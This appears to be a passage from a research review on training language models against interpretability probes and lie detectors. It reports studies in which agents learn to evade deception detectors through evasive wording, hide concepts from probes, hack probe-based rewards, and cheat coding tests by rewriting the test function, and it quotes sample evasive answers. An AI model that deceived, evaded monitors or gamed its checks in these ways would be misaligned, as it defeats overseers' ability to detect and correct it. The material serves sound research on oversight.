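Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims than the original model made, with the probes also running at test time and choosing the best of 32 attempted repairs. Their detailed results show where this comes from:

- The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained model made 15.8 when nothing was inserted into its answers, which accounts for 10 percentage points.
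- When the system placed each correction or retraction into the answer and let the model continue from there, the number fell to 9.6. This is worth another 35 points, because the model became more cautious and no longer built on the earlier mistake.
- The corrections and retractions resolved 3.1 of those 9.6 false claims but wrongly changed or withdrew 0.9 true ones, for a net gain of 13 points.

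Much of the reduction did not require the concept reward. The original Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims when it used the same probes and its own repairs were inserted into its answers. Under the same conditions, with one attempted repair per claim, the trained model made about 57% fewer. Ordinary supervised training on the data used for the two reward probes gave a 39% reduction in a single run. The clearest evidence that the reward changed the model itself is therefore the 10-point fall without inserted repairs, along with the rise in the share of caught errors the model corrected, from about 4% to 17% without best-of-32 selection or insertion into the answer.

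The reward also discouraged the model from defending true claims. Maintaining a claim always earned 0, while any readable and specific correction earned at least 0.1. The original model maintained between 29% and 44% of the true claims that the classification probe had wrongly flagged. After training, it maintained almost none. Perfect correction and retraction probes would not have fixed this as long as maintaining a true claim earned 0.

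The researchers checked for less welcome explanations of the result. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so making fewer claims doesn't explain the result. With inserted repairs the average was 59.1, so greater caution explains a small part of the larger reduction achieved with repairs. On ten standard benchmarks, the biggest loss was two points, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 50.9% of about 1,000 comparisons.

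The reward probes worked about as well when they read the trained model as when they read the frozen copy. Choosing among 32 attempted repairs, the system corrected 22.9% of the caught errors using the trained model's activations and 22.7% using the original's. For successful retractions, the figures were 32.4% and 32.7%. The classification probe also performed similarly on both models' answers, catching 62% of false claims in the original's and 61% in the trained model's. This is the result one hopes for from a frozen reader, and it means a deployed system needs to run only one model.

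Prasad and colleagues think the agent might learn to evade the probes with further optimization. They also note that Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so any consistent errors in its fact-checking would appear in both, although they checked more than 500 examples by hand. They report that in about 3% of answers with inserted repairs, an incorrect repair near the beginning disrupted the rest of the answer. In one, the model wrongly denied knowing the court case in the question and then kept retracting its own statements about it.

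### A probe on the reward model

In an earlier study, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) applied the detector to the reward model to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Human raters often favour agreeable answers, so a reward model trained on their ratings can learn to do the same. The detector, a linear probe, computes a sycophancy score S from the reward model's activations as the model evaluates a response. The new reward is R − λS, where R is the reward model's usual output.

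About 400 examples were enough to train the probe, which reached 94% accuracy at the layer the researchers chose. At first they used only opinion questions, and the probe learned to penalise all agreement. They then added questions with a correct answer, labelling agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

To choose λ, Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 responses to each of a set of prompts and measured how much R and S varied among them. They set λ so that the penalty's standard deviation was on average 0.75 times the reward's. This is a sensible way to pick a multiplier when the two scores have different units, but it doesn't cap the penalty. S can be any number because they removed the sigmoid from the probe after training, so the earlier rule that a one-time bonus can reduce task return by at most λ does not apply.

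The researchers tested the new reward by generating up to 32 responses with the model OpenChat-3.5 and keeping the one with the highest reward. The task was to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. With the reward model UltraRM, choosing from more responses made the comments more sycophantic under the original reward and less sycophantic under the new one. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, the original reward already reduced sycophancy, contrary to their expectations, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

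This shows that the penalty can pick out less sycophantic responses, but it is a weak test of what an agent would do under training. Choosing the best of 32 responses makes any given response at most 32 times as probable as before and changes no weights.

A reward model is a convenient place for a detector because it already processes every response during training, so reading its activations takes almost no extra compute. Updates to the agent don't change it, which is also the main advantage of a frozen copy. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a typical reward model is "basically just a probe" because it computes its output with a linear layer on its final activations. By that reasoning, developers have been training language models on probe scores for years,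 with the probe on a separate network.

### Keeping rewards away from what the detector reads

Many AI safety researchers object to any training on interpretability tools, because it may teach a model to hide what the tools would reveal. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), accepts the objection for straightforward training of language models but argues that it does not apply to every design.

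Byrnes's counterexample is compassion. People can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs, which are activity inside a learned model of the world. If reward could freely rewrite those beliefs, people might learn to represent suffering in a form that no longer distressed them. Byrnes argues that this mostly doesn't happen because the brain learns beliefs and desires separately. Rewards train the desires, but they do not directly train the beliefs that the reward system reads.

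On 13 February, Byrnes added a correction saying the original post had oversimplified in claiming that this design creates no gradient that directly undermines the detector. Suppose a deception detector lowers the reward, and the agent already has two possible deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the detector. If the agent happens to try the plan that doesn't trigger it, the higher reward makes the agent more likely to do so again. The agent could also reach that plan gradually, if plans that partly avoid detection earn somewhat higher rewards. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed, because the reward does not directly create the undetected plan if the agent's beliefs don't already contain it.

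Byrnes's design removes the second part of the two-part gradient, and the correction concerns what the first part can do alone. The same concern applies to a frozen detector, because an agent that happens to find wording that scores better will repeat it. The next section covers this problem.

A frozen copy separates the detector from the reward more completely than Byrnes's design, because nothing updates the copy. But the copy also stops learning, so if the agent discovers a new way to cheat in a long training run, the copy may not recognise it. A team could also freeze only the agent's layers up to the one the detector reads and train the layers above. The activations the detector reads for any text would then stay fixed without a second network, though training could change less of the agent's behaviour. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests gradient routing, which would send updates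 from the concept reward only to parameters responsible for desires, but adds that it is unclear whether a competitive model would have such parameters.

### Fixed and retrained probes

A team whose probe reads the live agent must also decide whether to retrain the probe as the agent changes. Papers on this choice often call a probe "frozen" when its weights are fixed but the network it reads is still changing.

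In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) compared the options by backpropagating through probes for harmful content. They trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusal behaviour removed. A positive probe score z marks a token as harmful. The loss for each token is max(0, 1 + z), so training pushes every score down to −1 or below. A KL penalty on harmless requests protects the model's other abilities.

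With a fixed probe, the models' activations quickly crossed the probe's boundary, but the models stayed harmful. Harmfulness fell substantially when Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every change to the model, using current activations for the same labelled examples. A similar procedure made the reasoning model Qwen3-14B more honest. Updating the probe probably helps because a fixed probe measures one direction in activation space, and the model's activations can shift away from that direction without its behaviour changing. An updated probe finds the concept's new direction, so another shift brings little lasting benefit.

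After training, the models often reinterpreted harmful requests instead of refusing them. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" with chicken.

Nanda worries about retraining the probe regularly, for instance every 100 steps, even though he expects this to make the method more effective. After training against a fixed probe, a new probe has a good chance of working. Repeated retraining may leave the model with representations that no simple probe can read.

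A commenter replied by distinguishing three outcomes: the model changes its behaviour, it moves the concept to a place where a new probe can find it, or it encodes the concept in a way that a new probe of the same kind can't read. The commenter argued that Nanda was assuming a model that has reached the second outcome is likely to go on to the third. But a model that has so far moved a concept only between linear directions might keep doing that, in which case retraining the probe is no riskier than using the first probe was. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts much more optimization pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually destroy it.

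The experiments on language models have so far produced the first two outcomes. Libon and colleagues found that new linear probes worked about as well on the trained models as on the originals. Fel and colleagues ran the same method on Mistral for 400 updates. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, but new linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87. In the earlier *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) also recovered high accuracy by training new probes afterwards, and found little practical benefit in training against several probes at once.

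Nanda's outcome occurred in a toy model. Fel and colleagues trained a small network on a task for which one input feature was useful but unwanted. Every few steps, they removed the direction that currently encoded this feature. With 20 or more steps between removals, the network rebuilt a linear encoding, and a linear probe explained at least 90% of the feature's variation. With 10 or fewer, a linear probe explained less than 2%. The network was still using the feature, because its accuracy was 80% and the best possible without the feature was 65%. It had combined the feature with others in a nonlinear code, from which a small neural network used as a probe could recover the feature almost perfectly.

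The toy model shows a concrete way that what Nanda worries about could happen, and it suggests that the risk depends on how often the trainer retrains the probe. However, completely removing a direction is like applying an extremely strong penalty, and the result comes from a single run. For runs of a few hundred updates, the language-model evidence fits the commenter's view better. Nanda's prediction is about what happens eventually, and nobody has yet tested it in a training run as large as a leading AI company's.

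A team can avoid this particular risk by retraining a probe on a frozen copy, perhaps to cover new kinds of responses from the agent. No gradient reaches the copy, so repeated retraining puts no direct pressure on any network to make the concept harder to read.

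## Predicting whether the agent learns the concept or evades the detector

Penalising an agent's score on a lie detector can have three outcomes. The agent may lie less, which is the intended result. It may lie as often as before, but in wording the detector misses. If the detector is live, the agent's internal representation may also shift so that the same lie scores lower.

An agent can both learn the concept and evade the detector. In Fel and colleagues' number puzzle, for example, backpropagation changed both the agents' behaviour and their activations. The detector's average score falls in every case, so a team needs some idea beforehand of which outcome to expect. The most informative experiments varied how many lies the detector catches, how freely the agent explores and how strong the KL penalty is.

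### A lie detector that influences the labels

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI ran these experiments for *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They modelled a developer with cheap labellers, who prefer a convincing lie to an awkward truth, and expensive labellers, who can recognise lies. The developer uses the detector to choose which answers the expensive labellers see.

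The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive answer denies that there was one.

Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train the detector, a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then assigned a reward of 2 to a lie the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie it flagged. A simulated labeller chose between the two answers in each pair, picking the lie with probability

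exp(reward for the lie) / [exp(reward for the lie) + exp(reward for the truth)].

This comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one.

A reward model learned from these choices, and GRPO then trained Llama on the reward model's scores, with a KL coefficient of 0.1. The detector therefore affected the agent only through the labels, whereas in Goodfire's method for reducing false claims, the probe scores are the reward. The detector ran on the original Llama and never scored the agent's answers during training. Afterwards, GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive, and its verdicts matched human labels 91% of the time.

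### How many lies the detector has to catch

Let t be the detector's true positive rate. If the detector caught every kind of lie at this same rate, a lie would earn on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

The truth earns 1, so lying would earn more only when 2 − 3t is above 1, which means t is below 1/3. If we count choices instead of rewards, labellers pick the lie in about 0.73 − 0.61t of all pairs, which is more than half when t is below about 0.38. By either calculation, a detector that catches half of all lies should be good enough.

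*Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's summary of its own study, reports that models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught 60–70% of lies, but in less than 25% when it caught more than 80%. The change came when the detector caught roughly 70–75% of lies. The original Llama lied in about 22% of its answers, so training with the weaker detectors made it lie far more often.

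The calculation fails because the agent can choose which lies to tell. Suppose 70% of the lies in the dataset are flat denials, which the detector always catches, and 30% are half-truths, which it always misses. The average lie then earns 2 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.1, but a half-truth earns 2. An agent that could distinguish the two kinds would do best by telling only half-truths. Even if the detector caught 99% of lies, the agent would do best by telling only the kinds in the remaining 1%, provided it could recognise them.

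An agent with perfect knowledge of the detector's blind spots would therefore lie at any true positive rate below 1, while an agent with no such knowledge would lie only if the rate were below about 1/3. The real agents fell in between because they learned about the blind spots from a reward model, which had limited data. Of the 58,500 pairs used for preference learning, about 17,500 contain an undetected lie if the detector catches 70% of lies, compared with about 2,900 if it catches 95%.

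Cundy and Gleave tested a better-informed reward model by training it on the exact rewards instead of the labellers' noisy choices. The detector's true positive rate then had to be about 15 percentage points higher than with the noisy choices for the agents to become mostly honest. When the detector caught 70% of lies, the reward model recognised about 55% of the lies the detector missed, and the agents' lying rate was about 90%. When the detector caught 88%, the reward model recognised about 35% of the missed lies, and the lying rate was about 25%.

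Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's lower recognition rate fully explains such a large drop. Part of the reason may be that optimization magnifies small differences in reward. Once the best lie an agent can find earns slightly less reward than the truth, training favours the truth. In any case, a more capable reward model, which most teams would welcome, raised the standard the detector had to meet.

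The study also shows why a developer might accept this risk. Suppose lies make up 10% of 120,000 answers, and a lightweight detector catches 80% of them with a 5% false positive rate. Training the detector and reviewing everything it flags takes about 18,000 expert labels. The same number of random checks would cover only 15% of the answers, so a lie would earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average, more than the truth does. With the detector, the average lie earns 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4. The advantage disappears if the agent learns to tell mostly the lies that the detector misses.

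### What the undetected lies look like

One DolusChat question shows how the wording changes. An AI curating a virtual museum has invented a display about a company called PioneerTech reaching net-zero emissions, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's efforts. A plain "yes, third-party auditors verified this" scores above 0.999, while the truthful answer in the dataset scores about 0.00000002.

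Cundy and Gleave then sampled answers from a model trained with a detector that caught about two-thirds of lies. In one answer, which scored 0.0006, the model wrote that the exhibit drew on publicly available reports and that no independent verification was required. In another, which scored 0.000002, it wrote that nobody had verified the claims but falsely implied that the company was pursuing the goal. Both answers avoid the question, whereas a plain lie would directly contradict the facts. Cundy and Gleave could lower the score of a direct lie to 0.07 by hand, using words such as "unfortunately" that are common in the dataset's truthful answers.

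Many of the trained models' lies still scored well above truthful answers, though below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. The labels depended on which side of the threshold a score fell, so to evade the detector, lies only had to score below the threshold, not as low as truthful answers.

The new wording also misled the judge. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of the same method, compared the original instructions for GPT-4o with a stricter version that counts misleading omissions as deception. GPT-4o judged 23.5% of the original Llama's answers deceptive under the original instructions and 30% under the stricter ones. For a model trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies, the figures were 57.5% and 74%.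 A person reviewed the 33 answers from the trained model on which the two verdicts differed, without seeing either verdict, and called 28 of them deceptive.

One of these answers is to a museum curator who asks whether the collection is ready for a gala. The AI knows that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit, but replies that preparations are going smoothly and mentions a new desk. The first study may therefore have undercounted lies, mostly in the models that had learned to evade the detector.

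The detector read the original, frozen Llama throughout, so a shift in the agent's own activations can't explain how these lies went undetected. The agent evaded the detector through its wording. Reading the agent's activations instead would not have helped much. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes on the activations of the finished agents, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the measured rate of undetected lies hardly changed. However, they trained those probes on the dataset's lies, so a probe trained on the agents' own evasive answers might do better.

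### How freely the agent explores

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way to train on labelled pairs without a reward model and without generating new answers. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

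Cundy and Gleave trained models with DPO on the same pairs they used for GRPO. The table compares the results of three of their models on 100 questions with the share of pairs in which the simulated labellers would pick the lie, calculated from the formula above.

| Algorithm | Lies the detector catches | Pairs in which labellers pick the lie | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
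| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the second row, the labellers preferred the truth in most pairs, yet the model lied almost every time. GRPO samples eight answers to each question and reinforces the ones the reward model scores highest, so it can find and refine an evasive style. DPO uses one fixed lie per question, so the model can learn whether labellers tend to like or dislike lies but has little opportunity to learn which wording affects their choice.

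DPO models lied in less than 25% of their answers at the true positive rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic. The rate rose with very weak detectors, but *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that it peaked at 65% and that DPO models lied about half as often as GRPO models on average. Using an algorithm without exploration does not remove the incentive to lie, because DPO will still learn to lie if labellers pick the lie in most pairs.

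The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of exploration, because GRPO also uses a separate reward model and generally optimizes preferences more effectively than DPO. The DPO models may have lied less partly because they learned less from the labels. DPO also can't replace GRPO when an agent has to discover solutions for itself, as in much training on mathematics and code. In those cases, the exploration that the task requires may also lead the agent to find the detector's weaknesses.

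### How strongly the KL penalty holds the agent back

*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that, with a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the KL coefficient β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the share of deceptive answers from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. The reference model in these runs was fairly honest, so a stronger penalty for diverging from it reduced deception.

The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a rough size for this effect. If the reward model gives an undetected lie 1 point more than the truth, training multiplies the odds of that lie by exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. GRPO rescales rewards, so these numbers aren't predictions for the experiment, but they show why a penalty that looks substantial may provide little protection.

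With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, the KL coefficient made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave argue that the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to prefer them, so the penalty had little to restrain. A strong penalty therefore matters most when the detector is mediocre. Training without a KL penalty would depend entirely on the detector.

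Very weak penalties produced obvious evasion. At β = 0.001, nearly every answer followed one template, starting with a note about caution and the phrase "Initial reports suggest". At β = 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent. A team that looks only for strange or repetitive text would therefore notice the extreme case but could miss more ordinary evasion like that at β = 0.1.

### Larger models and a less sharp threshold

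The effect of model size on these results wasn't obvious, because a larger model usually gives a more accurate lie detector but also a reward model that needs fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty continually so that every agent ended up about equally far from its reference model.

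With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest. The largest model's result comes from a single run, but the decline with model size holds without it for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. These figures count only lies that the detector misses at a fixed, very lenient setting, which makes them comparable across runs.

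Two measurements taken before the final stage of training helped predict how much an agent would lie: how often the reward model scored an undetected lie above an honest answer, and how often the reference model itself told undetected lies. Across the Llama and Qwen models, the first measurement's correlation with the agent's later rate of undetected lies ranged from 0.52 to 0.94. In 12 of 14 groups of experiments, neither measurement was clearly the better predictor.

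Both measurements take little compute compared with a full training run, so a team could make them first and stop if the reward model already favours undetected lies. The second also suggests that larger agents stayed more honest partly because they started out more honest. The smallest original models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they made things up, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. However, the larger agents' reward models were better at picking out undetected lies, at least when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer.

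In the follow-up, lying declined more gradually as the detector improved, with no sharp switch between honesty and deception. Even very good detectors left a noticeable amount of lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result mainly to how they controlled the KL penalty and to training the reward model for two passes through the data instead of four. The range of 0.7 to 0.75 is therefore specific to one training setup and isn't a general safety limit.

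Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a cheaper version of the method, in which no expert reviews the flagged answers and each one earns −1, whether or not it is a lie. This is closer to a plain penalty on the detector's score. Honest answers that trigger the detector also lose reward, so the agent has a reason to avoid triggering it even when telling the truth. Cundy and Gleave had seen one model become much more deceptive under this scheme with a detector that caught 95% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find the same problem, even when the detector flagged about half of honest answers. In the standard setting, once the detector caught at least 90% of lies, undetected lies made up roughly 10–20% of answers, about the same as with expert review.

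### Measuring the true positive rate on the right lies

The true positive rate can predict the outcome only if the team measures it on the kind of lie its agent will tell. The easiest lies to collect are those a model tells on instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected deceptive answers from Llama models, which wrote most of them under an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response" and the rest without one.

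The detector scored instructed lies higher than truthful answers to the same questions in 90–100% of pairs. For uninstructed lies, it did so in 53–72% of pairs (chance is 50%), depending on the model and the detector's training data. At its usual threshold, the detector flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

Some of these uninstructed lies are so mild that they arguably aren't lies. In one, the AI discloses a security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful answer. But even if only some of them are real lies, the consequence for training is serious. With t = 0.09, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3 × 0.09 = 1.73, so training rewards lying even if the agent never searches for blind spots. A team could measure a true positive rate of 95% on instructed lies and then train an agent whose uninstructed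 lies almost all go undetected.

A detector trained on different subject matter can wrongly flag many more honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other collections of true and false statements and applied them to DolusChat. The agents ended up about as honest as before at the same true positive rate, but the detectors needed a much lower threshold to reach that rate. They report that a detector trained on DolusChat that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on the MASK dataset wrongly flagged 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. At the higher rates, the experts would have to review about half of the honest answers, which defeats the purpose of the detector. A team with no labelled lies from its own task also couldn't measure the true positive rate there.

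### Toxicity, and why some probes stayed accurate

Lie detection experiments with a frozen detector can show changes in behaviour and wording, but are less informative about shifts in representation. Wehner and Fritz measured these shifts more directly. They trained Gemma-3-1B, which had no prior safety training, to respond less toxically to toxic comments from the internet. They used a separate text classifier to label toxic responses, both for training the probes and for the final evaluation.

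In the DPO experiments, the original model wrote five responses to each comment, and a probe scored them from that model's activations. The lowest-scoring response became the preferred answer and the highest-scoring became the rejected one. A comparison run used the text classifier to choose the pairs. Separate experiments fine-tuned the model to imitate toxic comments, with or without a penalty on the probe's score that was backpropagated into the model's activations.

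The last three columns of the results table show AUROCs for the probes used in training, held-out probes, and new probes trained on the finished model. The original model gave toxic responses 22–23% of the time.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
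| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO with probes reduced toxicity, and the probes remained accurate. They were also more accurate than after DPO with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO favors keeping the features the probe uses, because the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected responses and the probe's scores determine which are which.

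A simpler explanation for why the probes remained accurate is that training never rewarded the model for changing its activations. The probe scored each pair once, using the original model. After that, the DPO loss depended only on the probabilities of fixed texts, so no change in the trained model's activations could turn a rejected response into a preferred one. This is enough to explain the result without assuming that DPO protects the probes.

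It doesn't explain why the text classifier did worse, since that run also used fixed pairs and gave no reward for changed activations. Wehner and Fritz's idea could explain the gap if pairs chosen by a probe exercise the probe's features more than pairs chosen by a classifier do. The gap could also be due to chance. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition with one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four responses. The AUROCs are also imprecise if they were computed from similarly few toxic responses.

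The fine-tuning runs are the opposite case. The text comes from the dataset, so the model can lower the penalty only by changing its activations on that text, and any improvement in behaviour is a side effect. The training probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.942, and new probes brought it back to 0.973, which looks like a slight shift in representation. Toxicity fell by only three points, and this may be noise, because Wehner and Fritz report 38% for fine-tuning without a penalty in one table and 40% in another comparison. When they increased the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000 with ten probes, toxicity stayed between 32% and 42% with no consistent trend.

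Penalties of this kind can still change behaviour, as Libon and colleagues showed when they updated their probes during training. The type of probe may also matter, since models trained in stress tests learned to evade some kinds of probe while other kinds kept working.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations for the DPO result. The current model would write new responses throughout training, and the probes would score them from that model's activations. Changes in the activations could therefore affect which response DPO trains the model to prefer. The probes should remain accurate over several random seeds if Wehner and Fritz are right, but their accuracy should begin to fall if the simpler explanation is right.

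## Using a detector as a multiplier, filter or baseline

A trainer can multiply the task reward by a detector's score, use the score to decide which responses count in an update, or put it in the baseline, instead of adding it to the reward as a separate term. The choice affects how much an agent gains from raising the score, and therefore from fooling the detector.

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tried one kind of probe in several of these roles. The paper is a student project for a Stanford course, and its training experiments used a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with one run per design. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. A program scored each answer 1 if it was right, 0.1 if it was readable but wrong, and 0 otherwise.

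### A probe that worked until it became the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained the model on the program's score using RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the token that ends the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be right. The probe's AUROC on new problems was 0.982. When they used the probe to pick one of the model's 16 answers to each problem, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model answered only if the probe's score exceeded 0.86, it answered about half the problems and got 98% of those right.

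The probe did badly as the only reward. Over 100 further training steps, its average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while true accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy was still 58% at step 20, but by step 60 it was 39% and the score was 0.95. In another run, which started from the model before any reinforcement learning, the score reached 0.86 within 20 steps and accuracy fell from 30% to 17% by the end. In both runs the probe ran on a copy of the model that the trainer replaced with the latest version each round, so the detector was only partly frozen.

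In the run from the earlier model, the agent learned a style full of stock phrases. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of these phrases each response contained, such as "let me", "step by step" and "therefore". Among responses from the model trained on the program's score, 15% contained three or more kinds, and responses with more kinds were more often right (a correlation of 0.32). A probe trained on such responses could learn to treat the style as a sign of correctness. After the agent was trained on the probe, every response contained at least three kinds, and the correlation with correctness was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the agent answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

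The phrase counts compare the final agent with the model trained on the program's score, not with the model this run started from, so some of the style may have been there already. The other run reached the same probe score with long responses that gave many answers, so the probe had more than one weakness.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether training had changed the effect of the probe's direction on the model. They added a multiple of that direction to the activations at the end of the reasoning, let the model finish, and compared its accuracy with that from adding a random direction. Before training on the probe, the difference ranged from −7 to +2 percentage points across three strengths. After the run that began at 57% accuracy, the difference was +8.3 points at the middle strength. As a control, they added a direction that also predicts correctness but had not been rewarded in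 training, and the difference was −1.5 points. They conclude that training gave the rewarded direction some causal influence over the answers.

That conclusion needs more evidence. The tests used about 100 unfinished solutions, and at double the strength the difference was −5.2 points. Most of the 8.3-point difference also arose because the random direction lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3%.

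### Multiplying the task reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy next used the product of the program's score and the probe's score as the reward. Prasad and colleagues also used a product, but their probe assessed truth and the other factors assessed the writing. In the Countdown version, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1 whatever the probe's score, so a persuasive style earns little by itself.

The model trained on the product gave a correct first answer 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the model trained on the program's score alone. With one response counted per problem, the difference was not significant (p ≈ 0.18). The experiment therefore shows that accuracy did not collapse under the product in this run, but leaves open whether the product improved it.

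A cap on wrong answers does not preserve the best policy, because the probe still affects what right answers earn. Suppose the agent can write in two styles:

- Style A is right 90% of the time and the probe scores it 0.5. It earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.455.
- Style B is right 60% of the time and the probe scores it 1. It earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.64.

Style B earns more reward although it fails four times as often. A style with success rate p and score s earns s × (0.1 + 0.9p), so style B would still earn more with a success rate of 40%. A plain bonus with a small multiplier limits how much task return the agent can lose, but full multiplication has no such limit.

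A designer can restore a limit on lost task return by letting the score s change only part of the reward. If the task reward is never negative, the designer can multiply it by 1 − λ + λs, which lies between 1 − λ and 1. Under this reduced reward, the best policy for the task earns at least 1 − λ times its task return, and the policy that maximizes the reduced reward must earn at least as much. That policy's task return is at least as high as its reduced return, so the agent loses at most a fraction λ of the best task return. With λ = 0.1, style A earns 0.91 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 and style B earns 0.64.

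Two details of the training code can stop a multiplier from working as intended. The first is a negative task reward. If a failed answer earns −1, a probe score of 0.2 changes this to −0.2, so the agent gets a higher reward for failed answers that score low on the probe. The second is GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward. When every answer in a group is readable but wrong, those differences come only from the probe, so the agent would train on the probe alone for problems it can't yet solve. Yeung and Ramaswamy's run avoided this because it used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Giving wrong answers a reward of exactly 0 also avoids it.

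Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the different outcomes to how much "gradient access" the policy has to the probe. The term is imprecise, because no gradient passed through the probe in either design. The change between designs was that the agent could no longer earn much reward without solving the problem.

### A multiplier that reverses the reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, compared multiplication with subtraction directly. Their agents solved programming problems and could cheat by rewriting the function that tested their code. Working code and successful cheating both earned a total reward of 3.5. As the detector, Wu and Tang used a direction for "taking shortcuts", computed from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. It separated cheating from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored between 0.51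 and 0.57.

For each response they computed z, the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeded the group's average. Responses with a z of 0 or less kept their reward r. The others received one of these:

- additive form: r − αz
- multiplicative form: r × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

The main experiments used α = 2. Each cell in the table gives the share of test problems on which the trained model cheated, followed by the share it solved when it could not cheat.

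| Model | No intervention | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9%, 1.2% | 64.8%, 4.2% | 24.9%, 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9%, 1.9% | 47.8%, 3.0% | 15.1%, 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0%, 11.5% | 47.9%, 13.2% | 18.1%, 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2%, 14.0% | 44.0%, 16.2% | 16.0%, 24.5% |

Wu and Tang argue that multiplication works better because it takes the most reward from the responses that earn the most. A simpler possible reason is that the multiplicative penalty is much larger at the same α. For any z above 0, the sigmoid in the formula exceeds 0.5, so the multiplier is negative when α = 2. A successful cheat with z = 1 keeps a reward of 1.5 under the additive form but gets −1.6 under the multiplicative one. With α = 1, the multiplier stays positive, and Phi-4-mini still cheated 84% of the time. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from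 the penalty's size and how much from its form. Size may not fully explain the improvement, since raising α to 5 in the additive form lowered coding accuracy.

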